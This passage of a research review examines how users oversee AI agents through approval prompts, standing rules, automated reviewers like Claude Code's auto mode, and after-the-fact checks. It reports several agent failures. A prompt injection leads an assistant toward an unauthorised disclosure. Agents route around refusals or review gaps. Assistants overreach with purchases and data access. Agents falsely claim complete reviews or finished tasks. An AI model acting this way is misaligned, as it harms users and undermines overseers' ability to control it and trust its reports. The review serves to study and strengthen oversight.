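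Mitchell and colleagues also infer a possible feedback loop. Developers use approvals and other signs of user satisfaction to improve their agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and simplified plans, making careful review even harder. This is plausible because other research has found that people tend to prefer models that flatter them, but Mitchell and colleagues don't demonstrate the loop in a deployed agent.

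One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real, but users might still learn which few details are worth checking, particularly if approval prompts present them consistently.

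Losing skill by relying on a personal assistant would matter more in some tasks than in others. Someone who stops phoning restaurants may forget what a normal deposit is and approve an unusually high one, which most people could tolerate. They might be much worse off if they also stopped reading their bank statements or insurance renewals, because a bad choice there can go unnoticed for years.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for developers and employers, and a few would work for a private user. One is for users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't shape their judgement. For a phone booking, users could do this in Gemini's brief. A user who has written "no later than half past seven, and only if the kitchen can avoid nuts" can compare the result with that. If the assistant fills in the brief and the user only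 approves it, that benefit largely disappears.

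## What happens when users must approve each action?

The simplest way to keep a user in charge of an assistant is to make it ask for approval before each important action. How well this works depends on what the approval prompt shows, what the user already knows, and how many prompts they have answered that day.

### What one click authorises

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks an assistant to reconcile some supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the assistant reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

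The user sees a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name. To answer well, they would need to know that the file contains raw rows and remember the limit they set at the start. They could open the file to check, but then they would be doing part of the work they delegated. If they click "allow", they authorise a disclosure that they had ruled out and can't undo.

One click can also authorise future actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it, although it could have shown the one-word change in plain language. One possible answer was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", where "sed -i" is a command that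 edits files directly. A user who chose that answer would also give up the chance to review later edits made with the same command.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters by showing each of 80 volunteers one of four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an assistant handling email, documents and purchases. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
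|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

For the invoices, the last display put the user's restriction at the top and showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Much of the poor reviewing therefore came from missing information. The evidence that organising the information helped is weaker. After statistical adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by about 8 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase.

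Even with the best display, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Their conditions were favourable, since they made only 12 decisions and half the requests were unsafe. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take a user almost half an hour.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many users click through by reflex, and sees a risk of approval fatigue, in which people answer repeated prompts less carefully.

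The approval rate alone can't show this. Suppose that a share *q* of requests are bad, and that the user approves a share *b* of the bad ones and refuses a share *g* of the good ones. The approval rate is then

*(1 − q)(1 − g) + q·b*.

If only one request in a hundred were unsafe, and people behaved as they did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, they would approve 91% of all requests with the shortest prompt and 85% with the best one. Almost all of that difference would come from people refusing more harmless requests. They would also approve 24% of unsafe requests instead of 55%, but that would lower the overall rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

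Users may approve an action because it is good or because they reviewed it poorly. To tell which, researchers need requests whose right answer they already know. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Once per session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

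Approval fatigue could explain that decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated reviewer. Still, even if people caught three times as many such commands in their own projects, they would miss more than half.

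A complete test would also measure how often the same people refuse harmless requests, since someone who refused everything would catch every bad one. It would plant bad requests rarely, during ordinary work, because people behave differently when they expect one every few minutes.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan may contain more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. But users can compare a plan directly with what they want, while they first have to work out what a command would do. A developer who can interrupt the user only once would probably do better to ask about the plan.

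### How people stop reading

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another found it exhausting to read and approve each one.

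Most respondents (77%) said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. But the testers in Anthropic's study mostly approved a plainly dangerous command, so people may be less selective in practice than they say.

Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. Someone who approves 40 emails in a hurry hasn't agreed to let the assistant send the next one unseen, but an assistant that learns from its user's clicks could easily treat those approvals as permission.

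A refusal can be unclear too. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with those refusals. A prompt that offers only "yes" or "no" doesn't let the user say whether they object to this particular command or to the whole idea.

Many users turn off approval prompts. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of programming agents misusing access to files, for example by deleting them or leaking passwords. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched approval off, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including six of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks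 routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

These counts show how approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often, because people rarely file a report when a careless click does no harm or when a prompt helps them stop a deletion. In 83 of the 290 reports, someone had found a weakness but hadn't shown that it caused any damage. More careful users also couldn't have prevented every problem, since the model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and failures in the software around it contributed to 218. Still, based on these counts, a developer who adds more prompts may end up with fewer reviewed actions, because some users will respond by switching off all the prompts.

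### Checking steps or watching for trouble

Users who switch off approval may still be paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

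Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

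The same figures are compatible with users growing careless. Users who are prompted for every action can object by refusing, but without prompts their main way to object while Claude is working is to interrupt it, so interruptions could rise even if people object less often overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had already received enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

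Watching an agent works only if people notice its faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how careful people feel, what they visibly do to check, and whether they fix the problem. In the study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the supplied tests. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden fault, but fixed the fault in only 28. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

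The checks were often too general to help. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. So even a user who interrupts frequently may miss important faults.

People who used AI agents more often were no better at fixing the hidden faults. Programming skill did seem to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. This is some evidence that experience with an agent isn't enough to make someone good at watching it.

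Participants were more alert just after an obvious failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task without faults came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, a single task without faults may be enough to make people less alert again.

Anthropic is probably right that experienced users oversee Claude differently, but its data don't show that they oversee it better. To test this, researchers could plant faults in the work Claude does for new and experienced users and compare how many each group stops in time.

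### Does it help to show more?

Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report from the research institute Data & Society, that showing users more of what an assistant did often doesn't help them notice faults. They describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Anyone checking the answer from the log would have had to read 7,230 words. They call for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning that developers should pick out the few signs that let a user recognise a problem in time to act.

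Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows why checking only the result isn't enough either. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, and by luck the numbers came out close enough to pass. The researchers noticed the shortcut only when they went through the steps. For another task, one of them used a simple graph of the positions of a fly's left and right legs. If the legs don't alternate as the fly walks, something has already gone wrong. The graph works because the researcher knows what walking looks like. Similarly, a user booking dinner knows their own plans, and could spot a wrong date or an unwanted deposit at a glance if the assistant put it first.

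By contrast, people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more information. But these volunteers read logs of at most 12 steps, and the full log was the slowest display to use. More information helps when people lacked it before and have time to read it, which is less likely in a long task with many prompts.

A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology firm used a web agent for everyday tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and guessed it, and only three of those users noticed.

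The researchers then tried several displays. In one small study, participants recognised 65% of wrong answers when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but only 39% when shown a flowchart of its steps. People often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. When the researchers tested a new display built around requirements and assumptions, the 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy was about the same, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Users might well prefer such a display, so developers should test whether it helps people catch mistakes before relying on it as a safeguard.

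### From programmers to everyday users

Most of this evidence comes from programming, including the Claude Code figures, the reports of file damage, the interviews and survey on permission requests, and the experiment with hidden faults. Programmers often use an agent for hours and may see dozens of prompts in a day, whereas someone booking dinner might see one or two. An everyday request such as "send this message to your sister" is also easier for most people to understand than a line of shell commands. Both differences suggest that approval prompts could work better for a personal assistant than for a programming agent.

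Watching the assistant and interrupting it when something goes wrong, on the other hand, probably works less well. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. A user can't test an email to a friend, and it's too late to interrupt the assistant once it has sent one. The user also has to be watching, and they won't be if they handed over the job so they could go to a meeting.

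Some evidence comes from outside programming. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people stepping in when an agent on a website ignored a limit they had set, such as a $100 maximum for shoes. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, eight of them students, about writing, studying and looking things up as well as programming. The interviewees described accepting work unchecked when they were rushed or the stakes seemed low, and some realised this only afterwards. One began checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues report an experiment with a simulated day of assistant actions, in which people explicitly approved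 most of the overreach.

Personal assistants also need access to email or other personal information, which 59% of the programmers in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they would never give an agent. Someone who uses an assistant to answer messages has already granted that access, so the prompt before a message goes out may be their last chance to protect that information. If the assistant asks only a few times a day, the developer can make each prompt longer and repeat the user's own instructions in it, as the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did.

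## Do standing rules or automated reviewers protect users better?

Developers can reduce approval prompts by letting users make some decisions in advance, with standing rules such as "ask before spending", or by leaving those decisions to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the assistant's actions in the user's place. Users have to write rules without knowing which cases will come up, while a reviewer sees the actual case but has to predict what the user would decide.

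### From a rule to an action

An assistant acts by calling tools, which are operations that a service offers, such as "create booking" or "send email". The rule "ask before spending" doesn't name any tools, so some software has to work out which ones spend money. Ting Yan built a program that does this for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, published in August 2026. The program sits between the assistant and the service:

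1. When the assistant connects to a service, the program collects each tool's name, description and list of inputs.
2. A language model labels each tool by what it can do (spend, send, delete and so on), how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.
3. When the assistant calls a tool, the program looks up the labels and applies the matching rule. If several rules match, the strictest one applies.
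4. The program passes the call on, blocks it or asks the user. It also asks if no rule matches or if the model had low confidence in its labels.

Suppose a restaurant's tool is described as "reserve a table" but charges a deposit on busy nights. If the model doesn't label the tool as spending, the rule never applies and the assistant pays the deposit without asking. If it does, the user gets a prompt even for bookings that need no deposit. The program can't tell the two kinds of booking apart because it labels the tool once and doesn't check the details of each call.

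Yan compared the model's labels with those of three human annotators. On 100 tools not used to refine the model's instructions, the model chose exactly the same action labels for 69% and the right main action for 90%. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Asking the user about low-confidence cases reduced this only to 11%, because the model was usually confident when it was wrong. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous, so everyday ones may be easier to label. However, Yan didn't test tools with misleading descriptions. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

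A rule can also be applied correctly and still allow something that should be blocked. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, a rule that allows emails to the auditor would also allow the raw invoice rows to be sent. They call this a "cumulative authorization failure", in which a permitted step completes a forbidden sequence.

### Yan's experiment

To find out how people use such rules, Yan recruited 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, which included inbox tasks, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, and reading the user's bank transactions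 and private messages.

Thirty-four participants approved or refused every action. For another 44, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The other 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan checked each action's category by hand, so labelling errors couldn't affect the results.

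| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from automated review was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules also didn't reliably save time, because participants spent about half a minute setting them. Over a longer period, that setup time would matter less.

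Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts. They approved by hand 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through, so the weak point was the approvals rather than the "allow" rules. If they had approved these prompts at the same rate as the people who reviewed every action, the standing rules would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than reviewing every action did.

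It is unclear why this group approved so much. Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the people who answered all 18 prompts approved the least overreach. The rule-setters most inclined to refuse may have chosen "never" and so received no prompt, but this can't explain the whole difference. For the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 participants received a prompt and 19 approved it. Even counting the other four as refusals, 54% of the group approved the pass, compared with 32% of those who reviewed every action. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already taken precautions, but the experiment didn't test this.

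The experiment compared three complete designs that differed in who decided, when, and how many cases each decision covered, so it can't isolate the effect of users writing their own rules. Also, 19 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group joined after random assignment had ended, although the results were similar without them.

The automated reviewer in this experiment was also unusual in that it could only allow an action or refer it to the participant, and it referred all seven overreach actions. Any overreach that went through in that group therefore did so because a participant approved it. The result doesn't show how well users would fare with a reviewer that blocks actions itself or sometimes misses overreach.

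Some participants may have welcomed overreach such as the travel insurance, and no real money was at stake. But before the simulated day began, Yan had asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle actions like these. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule later led to a prompt for a kind of action the participant had answered "never" to, and the participant approved it in 24 of those cases. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling highly in control, so a developer can't rely on that feeling as a sign that users are protected.

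Yan argues that "ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious compromise. For private information, "never" would have blocked both overreach actions without affecting any task, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. The others' choice is understandable, since they couldn't have known this in advance. A settings screen could help by showing a few examples of what each choice would allow, block or refer back to the user.

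### Constant prompts or hidden review

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions and finds three recurring aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary software that always gives the same answer. None of the 21 fully achieves all three. For example, plain-language rules are easy to write, but a model often has to interpret them. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

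They also tried five commercial products in May and June: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. The products tended to either prompt users frequently or automate decisions in ways users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail freely.

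The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it sometimes created an email draft under that setting without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. The setting's name led users to expect a prompt, and the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". An unsent draft does little harm, though, and many users would be happy not to be asked about one. The example shows how a product can appear to give users control while a model makes the decision. Anthropic may have changed this behavior since.

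### How auto mode works

The best-documented automated reviewer is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic made it the default on most plans in August and announced the same change for most Claude apps in October. As of version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode applies the user's own rules first, but sets aside any that would allow almost any command. Reading files and editing them within the project need no review. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to a model that makes a quick yes-or-no judgement. If the model flags an action, it reviews it again with more reasoning before deciding.

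The automated reviewer sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the files and web pages Claude has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that Claude can't argue the reviewer into approving something, and the files and web pages because they may contain hidden instructions. As a result, the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude looked up the ID or made it up.

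When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user requests them. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

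### How often reviewers get it wrong

A reviewer can let through an action the user didn't authorise, or block one the user did. Anthropic published figures for both errors in March and another test in August. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently soon after its launch. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it again in November, along with the reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code.

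| Test of auto mode | Unauthorised or dangerous actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real work by its employees | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not measured |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | 11% | not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 81% | 32% of those reviewed |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 54% | 37% |

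The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The 11% comes from the test in which paid testers approved 86% of the same commands, so the reviewer did much better than hurried people.

Anthropic also analysed sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic didn't assign people to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks using hidden instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models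 without auto mode, so most of that protection came from the models themselves.

The independent tests used requests that made the goal clear but not its limits, which explains much of the gap. Ji and colleagues also found that 37% of the actions that changed something never reached the reviewer. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file in the project, which auto mode allows without review.

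In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Across the three products, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A reviewer can't enforce a limit that nobody has stated, so these miss rates are a harsh measure of its judgement. But people do leave limits unstated, and a reviewer has to cope with requests like these.

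The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, and had the reviewers judge the 132 actions and the authorised ones again.

| Reviewer | Missed before | Missed after | Wrongly blocked before | Wrongly blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

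The first figure for Claude Code is higher than the earlier 54% because the reviewer gave different answers when it judged the same 24 actions again. A stronger reviewer model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. When the agents redid all the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, so the reviewer had nothing to catch.

Yang and colleagues took those sentences from the answer key, but real users would have to think of the limits themselves and might miss some. Stated limits also didn't always hold. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk, usually because the damage would be small or reversible.

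### Whose oversight is it?

An automated reviewer oversees the assistant by checking and stopping its actions, but that doesn't necessarily mean the user is overseeing it. The user has delegated a task to the assistant and now relies on a second model to judge whether the assistant has gone too far. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, users keep formal authority if they can switch the reviewer off, but the reviewer has real authority over each action.

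The developer also makes a value judgement for users when it decides how strict the reviewer should be. In Anthropic's March tests, the quick first check alone missed 6.6% of overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second check changed those figures to 17% and 0.4%. If one action in 100 were overreaching, the second check would prevent about 80 unnecessary blocks per 1,000 actions and let through about one more overreaching action. That may suit a programmer with backups, but someone whose assistant writes to their employer might prefer the first check alone. Developers have a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions, although they also suffer if their product harms users.

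An automated reviewer helps the many people who weren't already checking actions carefully. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. For those users, even a reviewer that misses 17% of overreach is a clear improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action.

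Who can turn the reviewer on or off also matters. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a project's settings can't switch a user into auto mode, so a stranger's code can't make that choice for them. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation says the company can temporarily disable auto mode from its servers, in which case sessions start with manual approval.

The developer's automated reviewer is therefore better seen as a safety feature than as a substitute for the user's control. It comes closer to the user's own oversight when it enforces limits the user has stated and shows the user what it allowed and blocked.

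### Firm limits, few questions and easy reversal

Some newer designs combine rules and review. In November, Amazon added an "Approve for me" option to its programming agent, Kiro. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) explains that the user's rules apply first and a model reviews whatever they don't cover. The model approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe, and asks the user when it isn't sure. In an earlier one-week sample of command-line sessions, users had approved 97.1% of permission requests. That explains why Amazon wanted fewer prompts, but it doesn't show that the new design protects users.

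The firmest limits don't depend on a model's interpretation. Google's calling system, for example, can't pay a deposit over the phone, even if it misjudges the user's wishes. A spending cap on a payment card would work similarly. For other limits, a specific rule is usually more useful than a broad category. In Yan's simulated day, "book the airport ride but don't buy any extras" would have allowed the ride and ruled out the insurance and the lounge pass, all without a prompt.

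Users won't think of every rule in advance. Yan suggests that an assistant could notice repeated decisions and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular person.

The best evidence for reversibility comes from Caper, a system that Wu, Chen and colleagues built for programming agents (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026). Caper runs each command in an isolated workspace and gives a reviewer a short report of what changed. It keeps the changes if the reviewer approves, and otherwise restores the workspace and tells the agent why. In one test, a user asked the agent to deploy a project with a supplied tool, which also overwrote a source file. Auto mode allowed the command because nothing in its text revealed the problem. Caper's reviewer saw the overwritten file in the report and rejected the command, and the agent then copied the files safely itself.

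Wu and colleagues ran Caper inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's reviewer, using the same OpenAI model for both. The share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on a set with harmful behaviour hidden inside tools, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on a broader set. The stand-alone version of Caper wrongly blocked 1% of harmless versions of the hidden-harm tasks, while the same reviewer blocked 62% of them when it had the full conversation but no report of the effects. Better information therefore reduced both missed harms and wrongful blocks, as it did when Yang and colleagues stated the limits.

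Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated workspace, so it keeps the network switched off. A personal assistant could use the same method to try out a reorganised calendar, but not a phone call to a restaurant or an email to a friend. Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This could help with some of these actions, but Yan hasn't tested it. A countdown wouldn't help a user who isn't watching, so the assistant should still ask before any step that could do serious harm, unless a firm limit already rules it out.

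## Can a user notice, stop or undo what the assistant has done?

Approval prompts, standing rules and automated reviewers all let some unwanted actions through. The damage then depends on whether the user notices the action, can stop it while it is under way, and can undo it afterwards. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) describes an investor who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table instead. The mistake was easy to notice, but cancelling the booking carried a $200 fee.

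### What the assistant left out

A booking, a payment or a sent message usually leaves something for the user to find, but an omission may leave nothing. Suppose an assistant manages a user's messages while arranging a dinner for Friday. A friend writes to ask whether Saturday would work, and the assistant doesn't pass the message on because it judges it unimportant. The restaurant offers a quieter table at half past eight, and the assistant declines because the user asked for eight at the latest. It also never looks up a new restaurant that the user would have preferred. The user sees only a confirmed table at a decent restaurant.

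A log of the assistant's actions wouldn't reliably reveal any of this. The declined offer appears only if the log includes a transcript of the call. The friend's message is listed among the many the assistant read, so the user would have to compare that list with the messages the assistant mentioned. The new restaurant doesn't appear at all. To find an omission, the user needs something to compare the log with, such as their own inbox or a list of local restaurants, and that comparison is much of the work they delegated.

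### Worse results that look fine

An assistant can also do everything its user asked and still get a worse result than another assistant would have. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, with $100 each to spend, then traded with one another for a week without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

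In the markets that mixed Opus and Haiku, people completed about two more deals when they had Opus. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was only $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically detectable difference, so people with Haiku, the weaker model, apparently couldn't use them to get better deals.

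Participants then reviewed the results of all four markets without knowing which model had represented them. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, they gave Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The rankings are weak evidence for this, because with only 28 people, the share of users who prefer the Opus results could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. Participants may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. An ordinary user would probably find the disadvantage harder to notice, because they see only one outcome, while participants could compare four. If the gap for buyers carried over to everyday shopping, someone who made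 50 purchases a year would lose about $120 without any single purchase looking wrong.

The layout of a web page can affect a purchase too. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had three models shop in a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four, in random order. The models had to pick something suitable for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. All else equal, Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product from the middle of the top row as from the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

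These models date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from products in the bottom row to those in the top row, so an assistant can start buying different products even though its user has changed nothing. The study didn't test whether users would notice, but they probably couldn't tell from one purchase, since the watch arrives and works. To detect the preference, someone would have to repeat the purchase with the products rearranged. Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or outside evaluators run such tests and publish how each assistant tends to choose, which is more realistic than leaving it to users.

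### When the assistant's own report is wrong

Most users will read the assistant's summary and not the log, but the summary can be false. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service. They checked the recorded tool calls to see whether at least one distinctive line from each file had reached the model. The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, and its report misled the user in 80.4% of those. Most of the misleading reports claimed a complete review, and the others didn't mention the unread files.

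The false claims hid missed defects from users. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that reported that their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users had a warning. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, though they didn't test this.

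The study had only five scenarios, which the researchers designed to demand thorough reading, so its rates don't carry over to tasks like booking dinner, but its method is more widely useful. The researchers could detect skipped files because they had a complete list of what the agent was supposed to read. Software could do the same for an assistant told to check all of today's messages, by counting the messages it opened. It couldn't do this for a request like "find somewhere nice", because there is no complete list of what the assistant should read.

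A report can also describe each step correctly and be wrong about the outcome. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that changed some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the task was unfinished. An assistant could similarly say it had booked a table after sending a request that the restaurant never confirmed. A copy of the restaurant's confirmation would be better evidence than the assistant's word.

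### Stopping an assistant that is already acting

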